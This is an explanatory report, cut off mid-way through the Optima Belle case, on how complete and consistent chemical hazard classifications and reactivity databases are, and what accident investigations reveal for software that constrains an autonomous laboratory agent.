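A chemical can have a detailed record for one hazard and none for another. The EU focuses its harmonised classifications on substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm or respiratory allergies, according to *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision*, an ECHA official's presentation on the European classification law (Annys, 2025). Other hazards need case-by-case justification, though the active ingredients of pesticides and biocides normally get a harmonised classification. Many older entries also include flammability and other physical hazards. Suppliers have to assess the remaining hazards themselves, so a binding entry that lists only cancer gives an agent no information about whether the chemical is safe to heat.

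The US Environmental Protection Agency has a broader tool, which combines official lists, screening programmes and computer predictions into ratings for 20 kinds of harm to people and the environment. *Preliminary Identification of PFAS and Other Emerging Contaminants*, a study of river pollution that used the tool, reports that it holds 990,000 scores for 85,000 chemicals, or about 12 per chemical. Several scores can concern the same kind of harm, so the average chemical has scores for at most 12 of the 20 kinds. The tool's separate "inconclusive" rating would help an agent distinguish missing evidence from evidence of low hazard. But none of the 20 ratings covers fire, explosion or decomposition, so a chemical with all 20 could still have no data on thermal stability.

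Classification can be incomplete even for health hazards that worry regulators. In a 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission counted 67 substances that authorities had confirmed as hormone disruptors or as persistent substances that build up in organisms or spread through water. Another 1,113 were under assessment. ECHA estimated that at least 1,650 substances could have one of these properties, which would mean that authorities had confirmed about 4%. ECHA described its figures for the remaining candidates as very uncertain guesses, and the count predates the hazard classes that the EU created for these properties in 2023.

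### Disagreement between suppliers

European law obliges suppliers of the same substance to make every effort to agree on its classification. In 2013, according to Atlason, suppliers had reported different classifications for about 25% of the 122,000 substances in the inventory. By 2021 the share had fallen to 21.6% of 205,900 substances, but the number of substances with conflicting classifications had risen from about 30,500 to 44,500. The European Commission describes the lower share as an improvement.

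These shares probably understate the problem for a laboratory, because they include substances with only one supplier, which can't have conflicting classifications. Common chemicals have many suppliers, so their classifications are more likely to conflict. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) writes in *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)* that most substances in the inventory have numerous different classifications. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 figure, unless the association means commonly used substances or counts smaller differences.

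The number of variants in the inventory depends heavily on what counts as a difference. Before redesigning the inventory, ECHA treated two reports as different even if they disagreed only about the label, and had about 680,000 variants. Annys shows that counting only differences in classification reduced this to about 380,000 for the same reports. A program that compares whole records as text would find many conflicts that have no bearing on safety.

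Some real differences are legitimate, because suppliers sell the same substance with different impurities or in different physical forms. Others come from unequal access to data, disagreement about what the data mean, or plain mistakes such as a wrong hazard statement, which Atlason calls common. An outsider usually can't tell which applies, because the public inventory leaves out composition and impurities, and ECHA does not verify the entries.

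The revised European law should make the reasons for differing classifications easier to find. Suppliers who depart from the most severe classification reported must give a reason, which ECHA will publish. The agency can also flag entries it considers incomplete, incorrect or obsolete. According to Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026), the inventory was due to start naming the companies behind each classification in July 2026, unless they have justified a confidentiality request. Authorities hope this will help companies find each other and agree on classifications.

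### Disagreement between countries

Governments publish their own lists of classified chemicals, and the lists vary greatly in length. Susa-Anderson (2017), in *Observations*, counted 7,951 substances for Taiwan, 4,803 for Australia, 2,782 for Japan, 240 for Malaysia and six for Indonesia.

The lists also differ in content. Chemwatch, a company that sells chemical safety software, compared official classifications from the EU, Japan, New Zealand and Korea for 12,452 substances. Korea and New Zealand had 1,494 substances in common. Where lists overlapped, fewer than 8% of the classifications agreed, according to a message from Sullivan (2013) to a chemical safety mailing list. The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds. If agreement required every class and category to match, two governments that both listed a liquid as highly flammable but disagreed about eye irritation would count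 as disagreeing. That liquid's record would still be usable for an agent's rule on heating solvents.

The comparison is also 13 years old, and governments have revised their lists since. But the causes of disagreement remain. Classifiers in different countries use different studies and have different expertise, and under the GHS they are expected to use judgement where studies conflict. Countries also use different GHS categories and editions.

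### Errors in safety data sheets

Laboratories mostly get their classifications from safety data sheets, where suppliers can introduce further mistakes. In a 2006 study, the US Chemical Safety Board examined 140 sheets for materials that can form combustible dust. None had all the information the board considered necessary for safe work, and 41% did not mention that the material could burn as a dust. After a 2007 explosion at Barton Solvents in Kansas, the board reviewed 62 sheets for common flammable liquids that can build up static electricity and found all of them inadequate. The United States has since adopted the GHS format for data sheets.

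The board chose these materials because they had been involved in accidents, so its results can't give an error rate for data sheets in general. A broader European inspection project covered 3,391 hazardous mixtures and found that 44% were incorrectly classified or labelled. The commentary *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly* disputes this figure. It points out that the inspectors' questionnaire did not make clear whether declaring extra hazards counted as non-compliance, and that the sample might be only 0.34% of the market if a million such mixtures are on sale.

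The complaint about the questionnaire is fair, because an extra warning is much less dangerous than a missing one. The complaint about sample size is weaker, because a random sample of 3,391 would give a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points however many mixtures were on the market. But inspectors may not choose at random, and if they target suspicious-looking products, they will find more errors than a typical customer would. The 44% also includes labelling faults that would not affect an agent's decision. So the project gives good reason not to trust a single data sheet, but the share with a dangerous error could be far below 44%.

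### One name, several hazards

Like AIBN, many chemicals have different hazards in different forms under one registry number. Concentration is the simplest example. Under the EU's harmonised classification, hydrogen peroxide (7722-84-1) is in the top category for oxidizing liquids at 70% or more and in the second category from 50% to 70%, while the entry gives no hazard below 5%. *GHS data* from RiskAssess, a service for school laboratories, gives classifications for ranges of concentration. An agent could also classify chemicals this way if the concentration in its inventory is correct.

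The hazard of a solid can depend as much on its form as on its composition. The EU has two entries for aluminium powder under one registry number, one for powder that catches fire on contact with air and one for stabilised powder, which is a flammable solid. Aluminium foil has neither hazard. From 2021 the EU classified titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen if at least 1% of it consisted of particles no larger than 10 micrometres. European courts annulled this classification, partly because they held that the hazard did not belong to the substance itself, and ChemRadar's *Update History* records its removal in September 2025. A supplier could therefore have dropped the cancer warning from an unchanged powder that month.

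Impurities can decide a classification too. Several petroleum products count as carcinogens in the EU unless the supplier can show they contain less than 0.1% benzene, so two drums with the same name and number can correctly carry different labels. Under its revised law, the EU treats substances with more than one constituent like mixtures when data on the constituents exist. This should make classifications reflect composition more closely, but software can use the composition only if the record includes it.

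Different hydrates and salts of a compound usually have different registry numbers, but their names are easy to confuse. Anhydrous aluminium chloride reacts violently with water and gives off hydrogen chloride gas, while the hexahydrate, which already contains water, dissolves without a violent reaction. Guanidine nitrate, unlike guanidine hydrochloride, is an oxidizer. An agent that shortens either name to "guanidine salt" in a search may find the wrong record.

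Names can also change while the chemical stays the same. In May 2026 the Australian regulator AICIS changed "Guanidine, monohydrochloride" to "Guanidine, hydrochloride (1:1)" on its inventory because CAS had updated the name. A program that matched names exactly would then have missed the record. Matching by registry number avoids this problem. SCHC's *Poster Abstracts* (2025) describes a comparison of classifications from Japan, Korea, China, Australia and the EU that used this method. But matching by number alone would still group the two aluminium powders and count their difference as a disagreement. A safer record would include the registry number, concentration, water content, physical form and, for powders, particle size.

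### Choosing between conflicting records

Some conflicts disappear once software sorts the records by form and translates their codes. For example, one sheet for TNT may have H201 and another H209, because newer GHS editions replaced the first code with the second. PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* marks H201 as obsolete but keeps it on the page because it is still in use. For the conflicts that remain, a programmer could have the agent use the strictest classification, the most common one, or an official one if it exists.

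A rule of always following the strictest record would mistakenly stop work most often on familiar chemicals that thousands of people handle every day, because these have the most suppliers. ECHA's inventory has an average of 20 supplier classifications per substance. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of reporting a severe hazard by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake among 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For a solvent with 200 suppliers, it is 87%.

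A majority rule removes most of these isolated mistakes, and the databases make it easy to apply. PubChem shows the percentage of reports that support each hazard class, as the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety describes, and ECHA designed its new inventory to highlight the classification with the highest agreement. But the rule also counts suppliers that have no data. Suppose 19 suppliers have never tested a powder for decomposition and leave the hazard out, while one has tested it and found it self-reactive. The majority rule would report no hazard with 95% agreement, even though the only supplier that tested the powder found one. Suppliers may also copy each other, so 19 matching reports could all come from one supplier's judgment. The rule would work better if it counted only suppliers that reported having data. European suppliers have to state whether they had data when they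 leave a substance unclassified.

Official records have had more review, and in some places they are legally binding. *Mapping the influence of hydrocarbons mixture on molecular mechanisms*, a study of air pollutants, lists the EU, New Zealand and Malaysian databases as regulatory and the Japanese and Australian ones as advisory. Relying on official records limits coverage, though. The EU's harmonised classifications cover at most about 1.3% of the substances in ECHA's inventory, and many have no usable entry for physical hazards. An official record can also change for legal reasons, as titanium dioxide's did, so an agent that uses one should store its date.

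The consequences of relying on the wrong record depend on the hazard, so the rule for resolving disagreements should too. If one credible supplier reports that a compound can explode, it makes sense to use the strictest record, because asking a chemist takes only a few minutes and ignoring the report could lead to someone losing a hand. For skin irritation, following the majority is good enough because the laboratory's normal precautions would be the same either way. For cancer, the harmonised classification is a sensible starting point because the EU has concentrated its reviews on that hazard. In each case, the software should keep the records it overruled so that a chemist who is consulted can see which sources disagreed.

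### Families of chemicals and shared lists

An authority can list hazardous chemicals one by one or define a family and include every member. With a list of names, software can make an exact match and a supplier can tell whether its product is listed, but a new compound isn't covered until someone adds it, even if it closely resembles a listed one. A family definition can cover compounds that nobody has tested, which makes it more useful for an agent that designs new ones. It will also include some harmless members, and someone has to turn the definition into a test that software can apply consistently to borderline compounds. According to Annys, the revised European law encourages classification by group where clear scientific reasoning shows that the properties of some members reliably predict those of others. One aim is to avoid testing the whole group on animals. For safety constraints,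 the two approaches work best together. The family definition flags a compound, and a named entry overrules it where someone has tested that compound.

In late 2025 the EU also adopted a regulation for a common data platform on chemicals, which will combine information that its agencies collect under separate laws on industrial chemicals, pesticides, food and other products. ECHA will run the platform and has about three years to build it. In the meantime, an agent needs automated access to the existing inventory. The redesigned version at first allowed only browsing, and in March 2025 Annys said that ECHA would work on downloads and automated access in the following year.

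Work on a global list has made less progress. The United Nations ran a pilot project for one, and Susa-Anderson compared the project's results for three chemicals, including dicyclopentadiene, with the classifications that governments had already published. Governments still maintain their lists separately. According to ChemRadar, Japan revised its list in April 2026 and China added five substances to its own a month later. In *Chemical Management*, Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation advises exporters to check whether each country requires them to use its government's classifications.

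## How do reactivity databases predict what happens when chemicals are mixed?

A hazard classification covers one product at a time, so an agent can't use it to check whether two reagents are safe in the same flask. Reactivity databases fill part of this gap. Some assign chemicals to families and predict what will happen when members of two families are mixed. Others collect reports of particular reactions that went wrong.

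The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) develops CAMEO Chemicals, the US government's prediction tool, with the Environmental Protection Agency, mainly for firefighters and others who respond to spills. It is free, and its phone app and desktop program work offline, according to NOAA's *CAMEO Chemicals*. The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, another free program, uses the same method and adds features for chemical plants, such as a list of container materials that certain chemicals attack. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), has managed the Worksheet since 2016. The latest version listed in AIChE's *Development History* dates from June 2019.

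### Reactive groups

Both tools assign each chemical to one or more reactive groups, such as "Alcohols and Polyols", "Nitriles" and "Peroxides, Organic". They treat the chemicals in a group as reacting alike. The method goes back to a manual that California health officials prepared for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980. The manual assigned about 1,650 substances to 41 groups. A user found the groups of two substances and used a chart to look up by hand what would happen if they mixed.

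NOAA turned the chart into software and has since divided the groups more finely. The number of groups rose from 47 to 64 in 2013 and to 68 in 2016 (NOAA, *CAMEO Chemicals Development History*), and NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* still lists 68. The number of chemicals is less certain. NOAA (2013) put it at 5,200 for the Worksheet, and later release notes mention new datasheets but give no new total. They also list no change to the reactivity data after July 2018, though NOAA has kept updating other parts of the database.

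The Worksheet uses groups because there are too many pairs of chemicals to list separately. In *CRW 2.0*, which describes an overhaul of the Worksheet around 2007, Johnson and Farr calculate that listing every pair of its 6,000 or so chemicals would require up to 18 million entries, many of them for pairs about which little is known. The 68 groups form only 68 × 69 / 2 = 2,346 pairs, counting each group paired with itself.

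To fill in the table, Johnson and Farr chose between four and ten typical compounds for each group. They always included the smallest molecules, such as methanol for the alcohols, because these are often the most reactive and the table is meant to show the worst case. They then searched encyclopedias, handbooks and accident reports for dangerous reactions between each of these compounds and any one other compound, and did no laboratory work. Two documented reactions were usually enough to mark a whole pair of groups as hazardous. Where the literature was ambiguous, the Worksheet's staff relied on physical data and their own judgement.

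Many entries had no published evidence behind them. Of 540 pairs of groups with at least one listed hazard, 297 (55%) had a citation for at least one of those hazards. Johnson and Farr kept most of the undocumented warnings from older versions, removing one only for a compelling reason. Citation coverage ranged from 90% of the known interactions for ethers to 19% for organometallic compounds. Chemists from NOAA and the Dow Chemical Company reviewed and updated the citations for the 2013 version.

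### Bleach and an acidic cleaner

Suppose an agent is about to empty a beaker of household bleach into a waste bottle that contains an acidic toilet cleaner. Before it can check the combination, it must identify both products. NOAA's datasheet for bleach, *Sodium Hypochlorite*, lists "Clorox" and "Javel water" as synonyms, so a search by brand name may succeed. For the cleaner, the agent probably needs the ingredients from the safety data sheet. In this example, the active ingredient is hydrochloric acid.

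The program then finds each chemical's reactive groups. The datasheet for bleach has an alert for a strong oxidizing agent, and the matching group, described in NOAA's *Oxidizing Agents, Strong*, has 174 datasheets. NOAA's *Acids, Strong Non-oxidizing* gives hydrochloric acid as an example of its group, which has 50 datasheets. Many chemicals belong to more than one group. NOAA's *Sodium Dichloro-s-triazinetrione* describes a swimming-pool disinfectant that belongs to four, so if an agent planned to mix it with a chemical that belongs to two, the program would have to look up eight pairs of groups.

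The program then looks up the entry for strong oxidizers mixed with strong non-oxidizing acids. Johnson and Farr reproduce an earlier version of this entry, in which hydrochloric acid reacts with oxidizers such as hydrogen peroxide to produce chlorine, a toxic gas. Some other combinations in the entry ignite or explode. None of the examples involves bleach, so the prediction for bleach is based on how other oxidizers react, as the method is designed to do.

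Finally, the program returns a verdict, which in CAMEO Chemicals is "Incompatible" (red), "Caution" (yellow) or "Compatible" (green). It also gives short statements about heat, fire, pressure or toxicity, and lists gases that the reaction might produce. An entry with toxic gas and explosions belongs under "Incompatible", so software that enforced the verdict would stop the agent from emptying the beaker. The Worksheet can also draw a chart for a list of chemicals. CCPS's *Know what happens when you mix chemicals!* (2016) shows one for bleach, ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and drain cleaner, with a red "N" for potentially hazardous pairs and a yellow "C" for pairs that require caution.

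The prediction for bleach and the toilet cleaner is correct. NCI Frederick's *Hazards of Chlorine Bleach* (2011), a safety sheet from a US cancer research laboratory, warns that toilet cleaners are typically strong acids and may release a significant volume of chlorine when mixed with bleach. But the table's basis for the prediction is partly wrong. In its examples, the chlorine comes from the hydrochloric acid, but bleach already contains chlorine and can release it with other acids too, as the bleach datasheet warns. If the cleaner contained citric acid instead, the program would look up a different group, carboxylic acids, and the hydrochloric acid examples would not show whether the mixture releases chlorine. An agent should therefore check the datasheets of the individual chemicals as well as the table.

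The datasheets also contain warnings that don't fit into a table of pairs. Johnson and Farr added 143 new or updated citations to individual datasheets for reactions they could not generalize to a group. The datasheet for bleach includes warnings that bleach decomposes in hot water, giving off chlorine and oxygen, and that cellulose-based absorbents should be used with caution. The warning about absorbents matters if a robot has to clean up a spill.

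### Collections of recorded reactions

*Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* instead records what happened with particular chemicals. Its editors summarize published reports of fires, explosions and other dangerous reactions, and cite the original for each. The eighth edition, from 2017, covers more than 5,000 elements and compounds, according to OSHA's *Chemical Reactivity Hazards*. The handbook also has secondary entries on combinations of two or more compounds. An earlier edition had about as many of these as entries on single substances, according to the publisher's page for the handbook.

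The handbook is useful to an agent because its entries are precise. An entry may describe the very mixture that the agent is planning, perhaps with the temperature at which it exploded. However, Elsevier sells the handbook, and a German library catalogue lists the online version of *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* (Urben and Bretherick, 2006) as paid, so a programmer would need permission to process the text. The programmer would also need a way to turn the entries into rules, because they are condensed prose written for chemists. The handbook also goes out of date between editions. The seventh edition, published in 2006, included information that had reached the editor by the end of 2004, and the 2017 edition is still the latest.

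The Chemical Safety Library collects reports of incidents that might never appear in a journal. The Pistoia Alliance (2017), a non-profit association of life-science companies and their suppliers, launched it so that chemists could report hazardous reactions from their laboratories. The idea came from a talk by Mark Manfredi of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, which also supplied early entries. Others came from universities, letters to a chemistry magazine, and events where volunteers entered data together. Contributors can report incidents confidentially, which should make companies more willing to share them.

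This library is much smaller than the handbook. It had 138 records by spring 2020 and more than 500 by spring 2024, after CAS had taken ownership. A storeroom of 500 chemicals has 124,750 possible pairs, so 500 records would cover only 0.4% of them, even if each record concerned a different pair from that storeroom.

The library is much easier to use by machine, however. Anyone can search it by name, registry number or chemical structure, or download it, and PubChem holds a copy. Its founders intended machine use from the start. infoDOCKET's *reference science database of hazardous chemical reactions launched* (2017) describes how an organization could load the data into an electronic laboratory notebook, which would then alert chemists who entered a known hazardous combination. The same check could run on an agent's plan. Access is free, but a University of the Sunshine Coast library guide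 notes that users must agree to terms of use, so a company should check what these allow before building the records into a product.

Software can also use at least part of CAMEO Chemicals. For *Assessing Reactive Groups and Reactivity Alerts in the CAMEO Chemicals Database* (2024), Venkatachalam, Bae and fellow students at Purdue University downloaded the database's reactive groups and alerts from PubChem in a standard data format. These files list each chemical's groups but not the compatibility predictions for pairs of groups. To get those, a user can build a list of chemicals in CAMEO Chemicals and export the resulting chart, as NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals* explains. The tool has its own terms and conditions, and some of its data come from private companies, so some of its content may not be free to republish.

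| Source | Size | Where entries come from | Access for software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAMEO Chemicals | about 5,200 chemicals in 2013; 68 groups | literature searches by NOAA and its partners | free; groups through PubChem, charts by export |
| Bretherick's Handbook | over 5,000 substances, plus entries on combinations | published reports that an editor selects | paid text |
| Chemical Safety Library | over 500 records in 2024 | chemists, companies and universities | free download under terms of use |

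These sources are not independent. Johnson and Farr used Bretherick's as their main source for documenting the Worksheet's table. If the table and the handbook both warn against a combination, both warnings may come from the same accident report.

### Three ingredients, heat and catalysts

The Worksheet and CAMEO Chemicals check chemicals only in pairs, even when a user enters a longer list. For 20 reagents, one chart can show all 190 pairs, but it covers none of the 1,140 combinations of three. A single reaction often has a starting material, a second reagent, a base, a catalyst and a solvent. These five ingredients form 10 pairs, but also 16 combinations of three or more.

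In most of these larger combinations, the third ingredient adds no new danger, but the exceptions can be severe. *Use and Misuse of Chemical Reactivity Spreadsheets* (Quigley, Simmons and colleagues, 2005) describes three common liquids that can form a powerful explosive when all three are mixed. NOAA's chart predicted only heat and gas when they were mixed in pairs, so a user could reasonably conclude that an open vent would be enough protection. A vent would not keep the explosive from detonating.

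The tools can also miss hazards that arise from a sequence of reactions. They list possible gases, but they don't work out all the products of a reaction and check them against everything else in the vessel. Quigley and colleagues give the example of calcium carbide stored near copper. A chart may show no hazard for the two, but moisture in the air reacts with the carbide to form acetylene, which can form an explosive compound with copper. An agent that adds reagents one after another regularly faces this problem, because the first two may have already reacted to form something else by the time it adds the third.

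AIChE's *Can we have Reactive Interactions?* points out that a table of pairs also treats adding X to Y the same as adding Y to X, although the difference can matter with strong acids. Adding water to a concentrated acid can make the water boil where the two meet and spatter the acid, so chemists add the acid to the water. Adding X to Y and adding Y to X are different commands for a robot, and 20 reagents allow 380 such commands.

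Johnson and Farr assumed the conditions of a storeroom or a spill. They considered pure solids and concentrated solutions, and left out reactions that occur only above 100 °C or above three atmospheres. The table's verdict may therefore be too strict for dilute solutions and too lenient for heated reactions, which include many that chemists run on purpose. Software that uses the table should compare the planned temperature with the 100 °C limit and treat any "Compatible" verdict above it as missing information.

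The predictions don't include reaction rates or amounts of heat. If a reaction releases enough heat to warm its liquid by 100 °C, the liquid could boil over if the heat comes out within a minute, but a small flask will lose the heat nearly as fast as it forms if the reaction takes a day. The fast and slow reactions could have the same hazard statement in the table. Johnson and Farr refer users to other software for estimates of heat. NOAA added rate measurements from Argonne National Laboratory in 2004, but only for about 50 substances that react with water.

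The predictions also don't account for catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being used up, but a program can detect some of them. Since 2013, CAMEO Chemicals has had an alert for chemicals with known catalytic activity, such as hydrochloric acid. Another alert marks chemicals that decompose at elevated temperatures. Neither alert identifies the hazardous reaction, but software could use either one to decide when the prediction for a pair of chemicals isn't enough.

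### Coarse groups and false alarms

Because two documented reactions are enough to mark a pair of groups, the table produces many false alarms. Johnson and Farr acknowledge this and say some warnings in earlier versions seemed nonsensical. Quigley and colleagues found that NOAA's chart predicted a possible fire from hydrochloric acid and calcium hydroxide, a mixture that gets hot but contains nothing that can burn. They also note that potassium cyanide and potassium ferricyanide behave very differently despite their similar names, so a rule for all cyanides is likely to be wrong about one of them.

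The current groups still put together chemicals that a chemist would classify separately. AIBN shares the group "Azo, Diazo, Azido, Hydrazine, and Azide Compounds" with hydrazine, a toxic liquid and strong reducing agent, and sodium azide, a salt that gives off a poisonous gas with acids. A warning that is right for hydrazine or sodium azide can easily be irrelevant to AIBN, since chemists mostly worry about what AIBN does when heated.

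Smaller groups would help, but they would require more evidence. If NOAA split each of the 68 groups in two, the table would have 136 × 137 / 2 = 9,316 pairs, almost four times as many. Even when there were only 43 groups, 45% of the hazardous pairs had no citation from the literature.

Coarse groups also cover chemicals that nobody has entered individually. NOAA advises users who can't find a chemical to enter its reactive group instead. An agent could do the same with a novel compound. If the compound's structure shows that it is an aromatic amine, the agent can look up "Amines, Aromatic" and get a prediction for every other group within seconds of proposing the compound. With a database of individual pairs, somebody would have to write about 6,000 entries to cover the compound against 6,000 others. According to AIChE's *CRW Overview*, the Worksheet also lets users create datasheets for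 their own products, so a laboratory could add its new compounds as it makes them.

False alarms matter less for waste and storage than for synthesis. If the table wrongly keeps two liquids apart, the laboratory just uses an extra bottle. An agent could follow the table strictly for these decisions, and the bleach example shows why it should. In synthesis, chemists mix chemicals because they react. Neutralizing an acid with a base releases heat but is routine, so banning every pair with a predicted reaction would prevent much of the work. For planned reactions, the table's prediction is more useful as a reason to examine the evidence behind it, which usually takes a chemist. Johnson and Farr likewise recommend confirming ambiguous warnings through further literature, calculations or experiments before using them for process safety.

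Safety data sheets aren't an easy alternative. Quigley and colleagues observe that the sheets' lists of incompatible materials typically don't distinguish dangerous combinations from those that only reduce product quality. Some sheets for acetic acid list all ammonium salts as incompatible, although many of these salts don't react with it.

### "Compatible" and "no known reaction"

A green result is harder to interpret than a red one. "Compatible" suggests that someone mixed the two chemicals, or at least members of their groups, and found no danger, but it could also mean that nobody found a report of a dangerous reaction. The difference is like that between a substance that falls below the criteria for a hazard and one that is unclassified.

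CAMEO Chemicals uses the heading "Compatible", while JNIOSH's Japanese manual for the Worksheet, *CRW (Chemical Reactivity Worksheet) Ver. 4.0 の使用方法*, distinguishes only between the program predicting a hazard and not predicting one. The manual's wording is more careful and describes the method better, since Johnson and Farr searched for reports of danger and ran no experiments that could have shown safety.

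A search that finds no dangerous reactions is more reassuring when the chemicals' hazards are well documented. Chemists have used alcohols and ethers in huge quantities for more than a century, so a lack of reported dangerous reactions with another common group is decent evidence of safety. For carbamates and isocyanates, Johnson and Farr found plenty of literature on toxicity and synthesis but few reports of accidents or of hazards in use, so a green result may only reflect the lack of reports. The tools are cautious about returning a result of "no reaction", which helps but doesn't make up for the missing reports.

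For single chemicals, the 68 groups in CAMEO Chemicals include separate groups for "Not Chemically Reactive" and "Insufficient Information for Classification". A program must not treat these two alike, even though neither produces a specific warning about a functional group. For pairs of chemicals, a laboratory could add this distinction itself by recording whether each verdict is based on a cited source, on judgement, or only on a search that found nothing.

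Copied charts make the problem worse. CalPacLab's *Strong Oxidizing Agents Waste Compatibility*, a chart from a laboratory supplier, marks strong oxidizers as "Compatible" with non-oxidizing mineral acids. An agent that sorted waste by this chart could mix bleach, a strong oxidizer, with hydrochloric acid, a non-oxidizing mineral acid, and release chlorine. Someone may have introduced the error by filling in a blank cell or swapping two columns. Quigley and colleagues found that institutions often copy compatibility charts without the original references or disclaimers, which makes such mistakes hard to trace.

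The absence of an entry in Bretherick's or the Chemical Safety Library is even weaker evidence of safety, because both collect only reactions that went wrong. An agent that searches 500 incident reports for a pair of reagents and finds no match has learned almost nothing about whether they are safe together.

### Have the predictions been tested?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of CAMEO Chemicals or the Worksheet against experiments or a set of incidents, so their rates of missed hazards and false alarms are unknown.

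Quigley and colleagues came closest to testing NOAA's chart when they checked it against cases where they already knew the chemistry. Besides the three liquids that form an explosive, they found that the chart missed a hazard in an ordinary pair, sulfuric acid and hydrofluoric acid. It predicted only heat, although the mixture also gives off large amounts of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas. These cases prove that dangerous misses occurred, but the team chose them to illustrate problems, so they can't show how often. Later, in 2009, NOAA added possible gases to the predictions and corrected 188 records in the Worksheet that hadn't accounted for the water in a mixture.

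Other evidence in favour of the tools is indirect. Chemists from industry and Argonne National Laboratory reviewed the 2013 version of the worksheet. Farr, Gorman and colleagues (2017), in *Expanded Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW4) for determining chemical compatibility*, report more than 200,000 downloads in three years and say many organizations prefer the worksheet to other compatibility tools. Experienced users would probably have noticed if it often missed common hazards. But they are also the most likely to correct a wrong prediction without reporting it, and an agent wouldn't make that correction.

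A simple way to test CAMEO Chemicals would be to enter the chemicals from each record in the Chemical Safety Library and count how many of the incidents it flags. If it flagged 450 out of 500, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of incident that people report. Measuring false alarms would also require mixtures that caused no trouble, which automated laboratories now produce by the thousand. Bretherick's would be a poor source of test cases because the Worksheet's developers used it to write the predictions.

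## What have accidents shown about gaps in the lists and databases?

Another way to check hazard records is to take a reaction that went wrong and see what a careful person could have looked up beforehand. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate, did this for a large set of incidents in 2002 and in much more detail for a fatal explosion in 2020.

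### 167 incidents

CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) is old but still useful because it covers 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. In each one, an uncontrolled chemical reaction caused deaths, injuries, major damage, pollution or an evacuation. The incidents killed 108 people in total.

The investigators searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports, and found none that was complete. Their search excluded laboratories, transport, mining, explosives factories and ordinary fires in air. CSB treats the 167 incidents as a sample and draws no conclusions about how often such incidents happen or whether they were becoming more common. The exclusion of laboratories matters most for an autonomous science agent, which may handle milligrams of hundreds of substances rather than tonnes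 of a few familiar ones, as a chemical plant does.

Incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the incidents. Another 35% were runaway reactions, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the surroundings can remove it. Materials sensitive to heat or impact caused 10%, and the type of hazard is unknown for the rest. A record that covers one chemical at a time would therefore have been of little use in at least a third of the incidents. A short list of dangerous chemical families would not have helped much either, because the chemicals involved belong to more than 40 classes, although acids appear in 38 incidents and oxidizers in 20.

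Only a quarter of the incidents happened in reactors. More than 65% involved storage tanks, drums, dryers and other equipment. In 1997, an explosion at a warehouse in Arkansas killed three firefighters, probably because sacks of pesticide stood too close to a hot pipe and decomposed. An agent's safety constraints should therefore cover storage and waste as well as synthesis steps.

### The NFPA instability rating

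Since 1992, the US federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has required companies to manage the safety of processes that use large enough amounts of flammable chemicals or of 137 listed chemicals. For reactive chemicals, OSHA relied on a 1975 standard from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire codes. OSHA took the 38 substances that the standard rated 3 or 4 for instability.

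The rating is the number in the yellow part of the diamond-shaped sign on many American tanks and laboratory doors. The table shows what each rating means and how the 167 incidents were distributed.

| NFPA instability rating | Meaning | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | can explode at normal temperature and pressure | 3% |
| 3 | can explode, but needs a strong trigger or heating in a confined space | 8% |
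| 2 | changes violently at high temperature and pressure | 20% |
| 1 | normally stable, but can become unstable at high temperature and pressure | 11% |
| 0 | normally stable, even in a fire | 21% |
| no rating | not in the NFPA standards | 36% |

Nearly 60% of the incidents involved chemicals with a rating of 0 or no rating. Half involved chemicals that OSHA's rule didn't cover, 30% involved chemicals that it did, and the investigators couldn't tell for the other 20%. They applied the rule's list to every incident, including those from before 1992, so the OSHA percentages reflect what the list contained, not how well OSHA enforced the rule.

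The ratings were not necessarily wrong. NFPA designed them for emergency crews, who need to know whether a container might explode as they approach it. The ratings describe how unstable a substance is by itself in storage. They leave out reactions with chemicals other than water, process temperatures, and impurities that act as catalysts. NFPA changed the name from "reactivity" to "instability" in 1996 to make this clearer. It also told the board that the ratings were insufficient as the sole basis for a regulatory list.

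An explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five people in 1995. Workers were blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2, when water got into the blender. Neither ingredient was on OSHA's list, and NFPA had no rating for the blend, but the company that had ordered it had rated it 3 on its own data sheet. Software that looked up only the ingredients would have found two modest ratings and missed the serious warning on the product's data sheet.

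A programmer could also use the ratings more cautiously than OSHA did. An agent that escalated only for chemicals rated 3 or 4 would have stopped for 11% of the incidents. Escalating for unrated chemicals too would have raised this to 47%, a larger increase than from adding chemicals rated 2 (20 points) or 1 (11 points). However, the 1975 standard rated only 325 chemicals, so an agent with this rule would have escalated for almost every chemical. It would still have missed the 21% of incidents in which the chemical was rated 0.

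### The explosion at Optima Belle

CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) describes a case in which people did consult the records. The chemical was sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a white disinfectant powder that releases chlorine. "Dihydrate" means its crystals contain two water molecules for each molecule of the compound. The manufacturer, Clearon, wanted to sell the anhydrous (water-free) form because the pandemic had increased demand for disinfectants. Through a broker, it hired Optima Belle, a West Virginia company, to remove the water.

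Clearon had done this before by blowing hot air through the powder at atmospheric pressure, which swept away any gas. Optima Belle used a closed, rotating metal dryer with steam in its outer jacket and a vacuum line to draw off vapour. None of the companies had used this method on the powder before, and they didn't test it on a small scale. The first batch weighed about 4,000 kilograms. The plan was to heat it to 120 °C without letting it exceed 130 °C.

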